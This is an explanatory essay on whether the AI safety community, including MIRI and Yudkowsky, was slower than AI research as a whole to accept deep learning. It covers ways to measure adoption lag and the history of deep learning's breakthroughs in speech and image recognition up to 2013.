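# Was AI safety research slower to accept deep learning than AI research as a whole?

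## The charge of lateness and the reply that everyone was late

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn their own features from data. Most AI researchers adopted it between 2012 and 2018, though some fields moved faster than others. A much smaller group of researchers and writers, the AI safety community, spent those years studying whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say this community noticed deep learning late and kept reasoning about hand-coded programs and idealised rational agents while engineers elsewhere were building neural networks. A common reply is that mainstream AI researchers were late too.

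Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) contains both the charge and the reply. It is a review in Asterisk magazine of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president. Collier, who says she is seriously worried about superintelligent AI, writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts from around 2008 described AIs that programmers would code by hand, each with a custom design. She adds that he was "highly skeptical of neural networks" for years, though he has since admitted the mistake. But she also writes that he doubted deep learning "like mainstream AI researchers at the time".

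That comparison is only a partial defense of Yudkowsky. It covers the doubts he held in 2008, when by Collier's account most specialists shared them. Collier doesn't say when he or the specialists stopped doubting, so her review doesn't show whether the comparison also covers later years. Her main complaint, however, is that MIRI's conclusions didn't change even though AI turned out to be nothing like the technology Yudkowsky had imagined.

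An earlier version of the accusation predates the deep learning boom. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He objected that the institute assumed a future AI would be an agent that tries to maximize a central utility function, a single numerical measure of how good an outcome is. He argued that existing software did not work that way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

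So at least one careful outsider had noticed a gap between the institute's picture of AI and the software of the day. But Karnofsky's other examples of that software were Google Search, Siri, IBM's Watson and the chess program Rybka, and none of these was a deep learning system at the time. A reader who took his advice would have stopped thinking of AI as an idealised agent without coming any closer to neural networks. Later critics, including Ben Garfinkel in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, have extended the complaint to Yudkowsky's whole forecasting record.

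### What deep learning is and what it replaced

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each computes an output from a weighted average of its inputs, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, uses handwritten digits as an example. The network takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. Its weights start out random. For an image of a 2, training strengthens the connections that push the output toward "2" and weakens those that push it toward other digits. After enough images, the network should recognise a 2 that was not in its training data.

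This is fairly easy with one layer, but with several it is hard to know how changing a connection in the middle will affect the final output, and in the 1960s nobody had an efficient way to find out. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, solves the problem by working backwards from the output. For each connection in the last layer, the algorithm computes a gradient, an estimate of whether strengthening that connection would increase or reduce the error. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradients one layer further back, and so on to the input. Finally, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the cycle, sometimes billions of times.

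Many layers let a network learn what to look for, so nobody has to specify it. In image recognition, the early layers come to respond to edges, and later layers combine edges into parts and whole objects.

Before deep learning, vision researchers had to design features by hand. These features were procedures that turned an image into a list of numbers, for instance by counting how many edges ran in each direction in each small patch. A simple classifier, often a support vector machine, then sorted the lists into categories. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples.

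Speech engineers treated sound in much the same way. They cut a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, described each slice with a few dozen numbers loosely based on human hearing, and guessed the words with a statistical model of which sounds tend to follow which. In language processing, the standard statistical language model was essentially a table of how often each word had followed the two or three words before it. To find people's names in a text, for example, researchers picked out useful cues by hand (capital letters, word endings, neighbouring words) and fed them to a classifier.

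Symbolic AI researchers built programs on explicit symbols, logic, search and planning, and often wrote down a program's knowledge themselves as facts and rules. A vision researcher could replace one component with a neural network and check whether the error rate fell, but someone who had spent a career on automated reasoning usually had no such component to replace. They had to accept a different idea of how to build AI in order to accept deep learning.

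### Why researchers doubted neural networks in the 2000s

Neural networks had disappointed people twice by then. Enthusiasm for single-layer networks cooled once researchers realised how little such networks could compute. Backpropagation set off a second wave, and by the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to process cheques. At one point these networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. But when LeCun and others tried larger and more complex images, the results were poor, and many researchers switched to support vector machines and other methods with more elegant mathematics.

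Several people remember neural networks being out of favour. Lee took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 and came away thinking that they were a backwater. David Krueger, now a deep learning and AI safety researcher, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* a five-minute introduction to deep learning at a Texas medical college in 2009, which ended with the conventional wisdom that the networks "don't work". Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled images, wrote in her memoir that most of her colleagues regarded the neural network as a museum piece. Contest results from the time support these recollections, which matters because people who remember an upset tend to exaggerate how settled things were before it. Support vector machines won Li's ImageNet competition in both 2010 and 2011.

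The doubters were largely right about the networks they could build, but they wrongly assumed that size would make little difference. LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights. AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had eight layers and 60 million weights, and Understanding AI finds few other differences in design. A network of that size needed graphics chips that did not exist in the 1990s and far more labelled pictures than anyone had collected by then.

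This limits what the blog posts of 2008 can prove. Anyone who dismissed neural networks that year made a poor long-range forecast, as did most specialists, but anyone who still dismissed them in 2015 was disregarding published results. People can be late in responding to evidence only once it exists. For deep learning, that was from about 2009 for a few insiders (Hinton's group had by then trained a speech network on graphics chips, with results that surprised Hinton himself) and from late 2012 for everyone else.

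### The safety community around 2012

The group accused of lateness was tiny. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote that the two organisations working most directly on the risk from AI were his own and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also had a readership, mainly on LessWrong, a group blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier posts. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the period's work as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transform the human condition through technology, and lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders.

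The number of people doing research is harder to establish. In a 2012 Reddit Q&A, Muehlhauser said that fewer than five people worked full-time on serious technical research into "Friendly AI" (AI with goals that suit human beings). He was arguing that the field needed to grow, so he had a reason to count strictly. MIRI's newsletter *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2012) gives a looser count of eight people, including Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, whom it thanked for their recent research. A LessWrong post, *Fun fact of the day* (2012), listed only five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011.

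MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal from that December, described the institute's first 12 years as mostly movement-building, through conferences and LessWrong. The appeal, which came within weeks of AlexNet's victory, also announced that the institute would now turn to research. The institute had little research programme before 2013, so criticism of its choice of programme should probably focus on the choices it made from then on.

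*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the combined spending of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2014 at $1.75 million, and found that these two did almost all the work in the field that year. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them technical. Of the 70 technical groups on McAleese's list, only four have founding dates of 2012 or earlier: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom McAleese counts as a group of one. That count is too high, because DeepMind's date is when the company was founded, and most of the three or four safety researchers it had at the end of 2016 had only just arrived.

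Such small numbers make any comparison with AI research lopsided. Thousands of people worked in computer vision, and the date when the field adopted a method is an average over all of them. For the safety community of 2012, that date may be when two or three people changed their minds. A community that gains most of its members after 2014 can also come to accept deep learning without any of its early members doing so.

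The evidence is indirect, but it all suggests that very few of them had training in machine learning. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that he saw no qualifications or achievements that specifically suited the institute's staff to understanding the key issues in AI. Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely out of concern about human extinction, a couple of years after Owain Evans. His count leaves out anyone who became concerned while already in the field, or who held both interests from the start. Shane Legg, for instance, was commenting on Yudkowsky's posts before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Still, if Krueger is even roughly right, hardly anyone had yet studied machine learning for the sake of safety.

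Deep learning researchers had just as little contact with AI safety. Before Krueger went to Montreal, then one of the leading centres of deep learning, he thought the experts there might have good reasons not to worry about extinction, might look forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought about it. He found that most of them had not really thought about it. He also recalls that deep learning was still a fringe subject when he took it up, with only a handful of research groups, and that talk of an AI takeover was even more fringe.

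### Three possible answers

The safety community may have been slower to accept deep learning. Yudkowsky being wrong in 2008 isn't enough to establish this, because it is true only if AI researchers accepted deep learning sooner, counting from the same events and using the same test of acceptance.

People who reply that everyone was late generally mean that AI as a whole was slow to accept deep learning and that the safety community was typical of the field. That may be so, but "everyone" includes speech engineers, linguists and logicians, who had different reasons to change their methods and no obvious reason to change them in the same year. The safety community could have been slower than one of these groups and quicker than another, in which case the reply's truth would depend on which group the speaker had in mind.

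The two groups may have faced different questions, in which case it makes little sense to rank them by how quickly they accepted deep learning. A vision researcher wants to know which method labels the most photographs correctly, and can test it. A safety researcher in 2012 wanted to know what would be true of an AI more capable than any human, whatever method its builders used. The vision researcher could switch to neural networks without forming a view about human-level AI, and a safety researcher who thought the dangers were the same for every method could feel no need to follow image-labelling contests.

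MIRI's defenders have long said something close to this. Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that the case for his institute did not rest on knowing how anyone would build advanced AI thirty years later. The AlexNet result became public three months after that, so he cannot have invented the argument to excuse a missed prediction. When Collier anticipated the same defence in 2025, Max Harms of MIRI agreed outright, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), that the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on a particular architecture. He said the book discusses present-day neural networks partly because readers know them and partly because they show how little their makers understand about what goes on inside.

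The institute did prefer some AI architectures to others, however. In the same Reddit session, Muehlhauser wrote that a "massive soup" of machine learning algorithms, expert systems and brain-inspired processes would behave unpredictably, while a transparent AI that reasoned by probability theory and maximised a utility function would be somewhat more predictable. By October 2013, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods. He still wanted a different design, built for safety from the ground up, though two others in the conversation, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, doubted that this was necessary.

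His preference was about what people ought to build, so someone could hold it through any number of contest results without misreading them. But it would matter much less if nobody ever built the safer kind of machine. To judge how likely that was, Muehlhauser and his colleagues needed a view on how far deep learning would go.

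## What counts as accepting deep learning, and how to measure a lag

Accepting deep learning can mean three things, and anyone who says that a group was late to accept it has to say which they mean. The first is using deep learning at all, which takes only a few members who rely on it in their work. The second is making it standard, so that most members choose it unless they have a reason not to. The third is seeing it as the most likely route to human-level AI.

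One person can accept deep learning as useful and standard and still reject it as the expected route. For example, a researcher who trains networks to find tumours in scans may use only deep learning, and know that her colleagues do the same, yet think that a machine with common sense will also need explicit rules and logic. She isn't contradicting herself, because she can learn little about common sense from error rates on scans. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of deep learning's best-known critics, is a real case. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) quotes a 2018 paper in which he called deep learning a "perfectly fine way of optimizing a complex system" that maps inputs to outputs, given enough data. A reader who saw only that sentence would think he had fully accepted deep learning.

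Conversely, a researcher can accept deep networks as part of the expected route without using them. Muehlhauser was close to this position in 2013, if the kluge of machine learning he expected included deep networks.

Each group needs a separate date for each degree of acceptance, and groups have to be compared at the same degree. This is easy to get wrong because the surviving evidence mostly shows which methods engineers used, but what safety researchers expected. Suppose a vision laboratory trained its first deep network in 2013 and a safety researcher first described deep learning as the likely route to human-level AI in 2016. The safety researcher looks three years slower, but the people in the laboratory may still not have thought in 2016 that deep learning was the likely route to human-level AI.

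### The share and the lag

Let s(t) be the share of a group's work that uses deep learning at time t, for instance the fraction of a conference's papers that train a deep network. Given a threshold and a starting date,

lag = (date at which s(t) passes the threshold) − (starting date)

A threshold of 10% is a reasonable reading of "used", and 50% is a reasonable reading of "standard". For the expected route, s(t) has to be a share of people rather than of work, because the expected route concerns what people believe. The safety community's excess lag is its lag minus the lag of a comparison group.

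In an invented example, deep learning accounts for 10% of a field's papers in mid-2013, 30% in mid-2014 and 60% in mid-2015. If the share rises steadily between mid-2014 and mid-2015, it passes 50% two-thirds of the way through that year, around the start of March 2015. Counting from October 2012, when the ImageNet result became public, the lag is about 2.4 years. With a threshold of 10%, it is only 0.7 years. If another group passed 50% in mid-2016, its lag would be 3.7 years and its excess lag over this field would be 1.3 years.

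Economists have measured the spread of new methods in this way since the 1950s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why farmers in some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed much earlier than farmers elsewhere. He fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and crop-reporting district:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The slope b sets the speed, and m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. Adoption starts slowly because few people know the method, speeds up as more people can teach or copy it, and slows when the remaining people are reluctant or have no use for it. Griliches (1960) pointed to similar curves for farm machinery and for doctors' use of new drugs. The invented figures above lie close to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 1.3 per year, which would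 reach 90% near the end of 2016.

Griliches called the start date of each curve its origin. Stokey (2018), in conference slides on the corn study, gives this as the date when hybrids reached 10%, so there is precedent for dating adoption by a threshold. Griliches explained the differences in origin by when breeders developed hybrids suited to each area and when seed producers started selling there. Farmers could not adopt hybrids until they could buy suitable seed, so a late start did not show that they were stubborn. Similarly, a research field may start late because nobody has yet made neural networks work on its problems, and its lag then partly measures how long its members had to wait for a usable method.

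The ceiling on a field's share can also distort the measurement. If deep learning suits only 40% of a field's problems, the share will never pass 50%, so the field's lag at that threshold can't be measured, even if everyone with a use for the method adopted it within a year.

All of this assumes that the work can be counted correctly. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million papers from 20 fields for terms on a list that AI experts had checked. The list left out "ML", which can also mean millilitres, and "convolutional", which has unrelated uses in mathematics. They wanted every paper that engaged with AI in any way, including critical work in philosophy and ethics. That suits their question, but a similar count for deep learning would treat a paper attacking neural networks the same as one using them. Safety researchers and symbolic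 AI researchers wrote a good deal of criticism, so someone would have to read their papers to tell the two apart.

A field's share of AI papers can also rise because new journals and conferences publish most of them while the older ones carry on as before, as Duede and colleagues point out. They therefore measured how evenly AI papers were spread across each field's outlets, and found that the papers had spread more widely in every field. Machine learning gained a new outlet in 2013, when Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference for deep learning (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*). Adding ICLR to the count immediately raises the field's share of deep learning papers, even if the older conferences accept the same mix of papers as before.

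### Changed minds and changed membership

A field can go over to deep learning because its members change their methods or because new people arrive who already use it. Let e be the fraction of the field's work that comes from entrants, people who joined after the breakthrough. The rest comes from incumbents, who were there before it. Then

s = e·s(entrants) + (1 − e)·s(incumbents)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that entrants do 60% of the work and use deep learning in 75% of it, while incumbents use it in 15% of theirs. Deep learning's share of all the work is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.51. It has become standard in the field, though few incumbents have switched to it. If entrants did only 10% of the work, incumbents would have to use deep learning in about 48% of theirs to give the same share.

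This matters for the charge that the safety community was slow, because critics usually have incumbents in mind: Yudkowsky and a few colleagues who were already writing in 2008. People who reply that mainstream researchers were late too may be thinking of a whole field, including newcomers. Safety incumbents at 15% would look very slow beside a whole field at 51%, even if that field's own incumbents were also at 15%. A fair comparison would use incumbents from both groups, or everyone in both groups.

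The physicist Max Planck thought that fields change by turnover. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on the life sciences. Of the 12,935 elite researchers on their list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that these 452 had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years of life, the study used an algorithm to find other papers on closely related topics. It treated each resulting cluster as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite researcher.

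For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields built in the same way around stars who had not died. They matched these on the journal and year of the original paper, its number of authors and citations, and the star's age. They compared how output changed in the two sets after the star's death, or after the same date in the comparison subfields, so that a trend common to both would cancel out.

Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the gain made up for the loss. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%. The new papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere.

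Deliberate obstruction seems unlikely to explain the effect, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a government funding panel and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The effect was stronger where the star had been more eminent, which fits that explanation, though they treat this comparison as only a correlation.

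Planck was therefore partly right about these subfields, since their direction did depend on who was working in them. But the people who moved in were mostly established scientists from other subfields, with hardly any beginners, so the study gives little support to the idea that a field must wait for a new generation. The study also counts papers, and a scientist can write fewer papers on a topic without changing their mind about it.

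A bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI is that Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary progress within a settled framework, and they caution against extending their findings to fields with a different structure. They add that earlier tests found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. According to the literature that Bao and colleagues review, senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones.

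Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two main machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and scored how closely each year's papers resembled the same author's earlier ones. Authors who had recently published a lot changed direction least, as did long-standing teams. Past citation success made only a small difference. After 2013, authors who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but drew fewer citations. The citation gap was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew over the following years, so an established researcher who judged by citations had little reason to change direction at first.

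But these scores don't measure s(incumbents), the fraction of incumbents who had accepted deep learning by a given date. Someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s would score as persistent, and a statistician who dropped one method for another would score as adaptable even if they had never trained a neural network. The study does support the general point that incumbents with the most to lose moved slowly.

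People leaving a field also make a lag harder to measure. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists. Their references grew older by about a month for every year of their careers, and younger scientists were more likely to displace established ideas. In Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa objects that disruptive scientists may leave academia earlier. If so, older scientists would be more conservative on average even if no individual became more conservative with age.

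Bao and colleagues recorded 1,398 members of their cohort of machine learning incumbents publishing at the two conferences in 2012, but only 588 in 2015. Those who left tended to be junior people with few papers, and how closely they had stuck to their old topics made no clear difference to whether they left. This makes it less likely that the departures skewed the study's result, but conference papers still only track the incumbents who kept publishing there.

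### When to start the clock

There are three reasonable starting points for measuring a lag. The first is 2009 to 2011, when speech researchers showed that deep networks could beat the established methods of recognising speech. The second is October 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The third is the arrival of deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks to choose actions that earn rewards. In December 2013 DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

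A group that reached some threshold in mid-2016 would have a lag of 6.5 years counted from the start of 2010, 3.7 years from ImageNet, 2.5 years from the Atari paper and about four months from AlphaGo. A critic and a defender can therefore pick start dates that make the same record look scandalous or prompt. But if both groups in a comparison start from the same date, the choice of date doesn't affect which group was later or by how much, because it cancels out when one lag is subtracted from the other.

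October 2012 is the most practical common starting date for measuring lag. Bao and colleagues also start from AlexNet, counting 2013 as the first year of the shift, and they note that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later named AlexNet as the catalyst. One drawback is that speech engineers who had already switched by then get a negative lag, because they were responding to their own results.

One could instead give each field its own starting date, set when neural networks first worked on its problems. This is fairer to fields that had to wait, as some of Griliches's farmers did, but it also makes a slow group easy to excuse. A safety researcher could argue that labelling photographs has little to do with the dangers of a machine that pursues goals, and that the lag should be measured from the Atari system, which at least chose actions. I think that argument is somewhat persuasive when the question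 is whether deep learning was the expected route. It is a much weaker defence of someone who had dismissed neural networks altogether, since AlexNet was direct evidence on whether large networks could work.

### Groups of a dozen people

Shares work well for a field with thousands of members, but in a group of twelve, each person accounts for more than eight percentage points. If five of the twelve accept deep learning and the group then hires two people who already do, the share rises from 42% to 50% even though nobody changed their mind.

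Chance also matters more in a small group. Suppose each of the twelve has an even chance of having accepted deep learning by a certain date, independently of the rest. The share who have accepted it will be a third or less, or two-thirds or more, nearly 40% of the time. In a group the size of Bao and colleagues' cohort, it would almost always be within two percentage points of 50%. But colleagues in a small institute are not independent. They talk every day and often work on one agenda, so a single decision by a director can change what all of them do.

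Their output is no easier to count, since MIRI's early staff published too few peer-reviewed papers for a yearly share to mean anything.

For the early safety community, it makes more sense to date when each researcher accepted deep learning. Suppose a researcher dismissed neural networks in June 2011, then in March 2016 described them as the likely route to human-level AI. The change came between those dates, so the lag from October 2012 was at most 3.4 years and may have been zero. A statement from 2014 would narrow the range. One could then compare these dates with those of individual AI researchers. The main difficulty is that someone who wrote nothing about neural networks in those years may have rejected them, or may have accepted them early and seen no reason to mention it.

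## Contest results in speech and image recognition

The shift to deep learning is easiest to date in speech recognition and computer vision, because researchers in both fields tested their systems on shared data and published the scores. They trained on the same recordings or photographs, ran the finished systems on a separate test set and counted errors by the same rule. When a new method won by a wide margin, researchers who preferred other methods couldn't easily attribute the win to an easier test. Language processing also had shared tests, but its researchers turned to deep learning later, and safety researchers had no comparable tests.

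### What the network replaced in a speech recogniser

Speech recognisers of the 2000s first split a recording into short frames. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a chain of hidden states, each a fragment of a speech sound, with a probability of moving from one state to the next. For each frame, a Gaussian mixture model estimated how well the sound fitted each state by comparing it with bell-shaped clusters learned from the training recordings. A language model estimated how likely one word was to follow another, and a search program called the decoder combined these estimates to find the most likely sentence.

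The deep network took over only the job of the Gaussian mixture. As Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain, the network reads several neighbouring frames at once and outputs the probability of each state given the sound. The decoder needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, but Bayes' rule connects the two:

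p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

The term p(sound) is the same for every state and can't affect which one fits best, so engineers leave it out. They divide the network's output by how often the state occurs in the training data and pass the result to the old decoder. The old recogniser, a Gaussian system, also helped train the new one by supplying the state label that each training frame needs.

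A speech group could therefore adopt deep learning without giving up its language model or decoder, and could measure exactly what the network contributed. The network also suited the job better than a Gaussian mixture, which assumes that a single cluster produced each frame and so copes badly when two things happen in the sound at once. The usual kind of mixture also works best on inputs that are nearly independent of one another, which is one reason engineers processed the sound so heavily beforehand. The networks didn't need this processing, and on one phone-recognition test they made fewer errors when the input was less processed.

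### Speech results from 2009 to 2012

The first notable result came from the University of Toronto in 2009. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences that speech researchers often use to try out new ideas. The task is to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. They trained on 462 speakers and tested on 24 others. Their best network had an error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier method they listed.

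The Toronto result was a modest improvement on a small test. Hinton and colleagues themselves caution that gains on TIMIT don't necessarily carry over to large vocabularies and messier recordings. They add that another team got a similar improvement at about the same time by refining conventional methods. A speech engineer who saw the Toronto result could reasonably have waited for stronger evidence.

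Researchers at Microsoft, whose own system had just lost, were among the first to follow up the result. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury recall in their 2013 overview, *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, that the network was only slightly better than the best single system until then, which Li Deng and others at Microsoft had built. The Microsoft researchers compared the two systems' mistakes, found them very different and took this as a reason to look further into deep networks.

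In June 2010 George Dahl, one of the Toronto authors, joined Microsoft as an intern. Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, describes what followed. Dong Yu, a Microsoft researcher, proposed that the network predict senones, fragments of speech that are shorter than a phone and number in the thousands. Many people had assumed that a network could not learn so many. The team tested this on spoken web searches from mobile phones, with 24 hours of training data, and the share of sentences recognised correctly rose from 63.8% to 69.6%. In October, Yu presented the work at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia, where his colleague Frank Seide offered to help scale it up.

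They chose Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations that speech researchers regarded as very hard. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that a deep neural network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. This was a reduction of about a third, and Seide had hoped for 16% to 20%. The network and the conventional system it was compared with had the same 309 hours of training data. Another conventional system reached 18.6%, but it needed 2,000 hours of data and several passes over each recording to adapt to the speaker.

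Hinton and colleagues' breakdown of the Switchboard result helps to explain the earlier doubts. A network with only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) got 29.4% of the words wrong, which was worse than the Gaussian mixture. Letting it read neighbouring frames lowered the rate to 25.7%. A network with seven hidden layers and about the same total number of connections reached 19.6%, and most of the remaining gain came from better training labels. Speech researchers had tried single-hidden-layer networks two decades earlier and found that they gave too little benefit to replace the Gaussian mixture. Yu similarly said that commercial products had not used neural networks because the conventional systems had performed better.

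The 2012 paper by Hinton and colleagues, a joint statement by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, compared the two methods on five large tasks. The figures below are word error rates, except those for Bing, which are the share of sentences with an error.

| Task | Hours of training data for the network | Gaussian mixture | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
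| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The deep network made fewer errors in every comparison, even on Google Voice Input, where the Gaussian system had much more training data. The reduction ranged from a third on Switchboard to 7% on broadcast news. All four groups had recently had successes with deep networks, so their agreement doesn't show what the average speech researcher thought in 2012. It still carries some weight, because three of the groups were companies that could have kept using their own highly tuned Gaussian systems.

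Two of those companies had put neural networks into products before the ImageNet result of October 2012. In June Microsoft updated a service that makes audio and video recordings searchable. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) described the update as the first commercial release of a deep-network recogniser, and reported that the recogniser made 10% to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian systems and used about 30% less processing time. In August Google announced that its new version of Android used a neural network to recognise speech, which reduced errors by over 20% according to *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012). *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) later reported that the network had replaced a 30-year-old industry standard.

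Google did not switch all its products at once, however. Its voicemail transcription service, launched in 2009, still used Gaussian mixtures long after Android had stopped using them. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) reports that Google eventually rebuilt the service from scratch with neural networks and roughly halved its errors. Google's speech team plainly didn't doubt neural networks in 2014, but replacing a working product takes time and staff, so a product can change years after its makers change their minds.

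### Computer vision before October 2012

Most vision researchers did not expect neural networks to compete with their hand-designed features. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, writes that he was one of the sceptics in *What Led Computer Vision to Deep Learning?*, a short history in Communications of the ACM. He recalls a joke that putting "neural networks" in a title hurt a paper's chances at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that was presumably friendlier to neural networks than vision conferences were. Networks did well on some collections of small images, but vision researchers considered these toy problems. Malik remembers telling Hinton that he would need results on the real-world datasets the field already used in order to convince it.

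Yann LeCun encountered this scepticism in early 2012, when he withdrew a paper from that year's CVPR, the leading vision conference. In a letter to one of the organisers, which circulated online, he wrote that he could not answer the reviews without insulting the reviewers. The paper's system learned all its features, which he had thought was a strength. The reviewers counted this as a weakness, even though the system beat the published results on three standard datasets.

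The paper was very probably one that Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), a team including LeCun, released that February. Their program labels every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to, using a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the image. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012) appeared in June at ICML, a machine learning conference, so a different set of reviewers evidently judged the work more favorably.

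Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton told a similar story in a prologue to the 2017 Communications of the ACM reprint of their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wrote that the conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. (If they meant the same paper, LeCun had withdrawn it.) LeCun and Hinton were hardly neutral, and a handful of reviewers don't represent a whole field, but Malik, who was on the other side, describes the same attitude.

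According to Hinton's group, the reviewers objected because they wanted a paper to teach them something about how vision works, and higher accuracy alone could not do that. Someone with that standard could understand every contest result correctly and still see no reason to change methods.

### ImageNet 2012 and the doubts that followed

The ImageNet contest gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses for each test photograph, and its top-5 error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. By 2012 the contest seemed to have stalled. Eleven teams had entered in 2010 and fewer entered in 2011, when the winner barely improved on the previous year's result. Fei-Fei Li, ImageNet's creator, began to wonder whether the contest was too hard for the algorithms of the day.

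Hinton's team then entered the contest's first deep network and won with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. Averaging five networks without the extra training gave an error rate of 16.4%, and a single one had a rate of 18.2%. Averaging and extra data therefore account for about three points of the 11-point margin, and the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers.

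Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on the photographs from the 2010 contest. The winner that year had an error rate of 28.2%, and two years of work on hand-designed features had lowered the best published rate to 25.7%. The network lowered it to 17.0%, an unusually large improvement. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, and the team published its code, so other laboratories could check the method without a large budget.

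Alex Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at a workshop of ECCV, a European vision conference, in Florence. The room was full, and Understanding AI reports that LeCun stood up afterwards and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Malik, who was also there, remembers that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how far the result would generalise.

One doubt was whether a network that could label whole photographs would also be good at object detection, which means finding each object in a picture and drawing a box around it. Another was whether other groups could reproduce the result. There was also a theoretical worry that training would settle on poor weights, because it adjusts them in small steps and can stop where no small step helps, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Nobody could prove that the weights it found would be good.

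These were sensible questions, and researchers could test the first two. In November 2013 Ross Girshick, Malik and two colleagues released R-CNN, an object detection system. It used an older vision algorithm to propose about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, stretched each region to a fixed size and ran it through a network much like AlexNet. Support vector machines then identified what, if anything, each region contained. The team had trained the network first on ImageNet and then on the much smaller set of pictures for PASCAL VOC, the standard detection contest.

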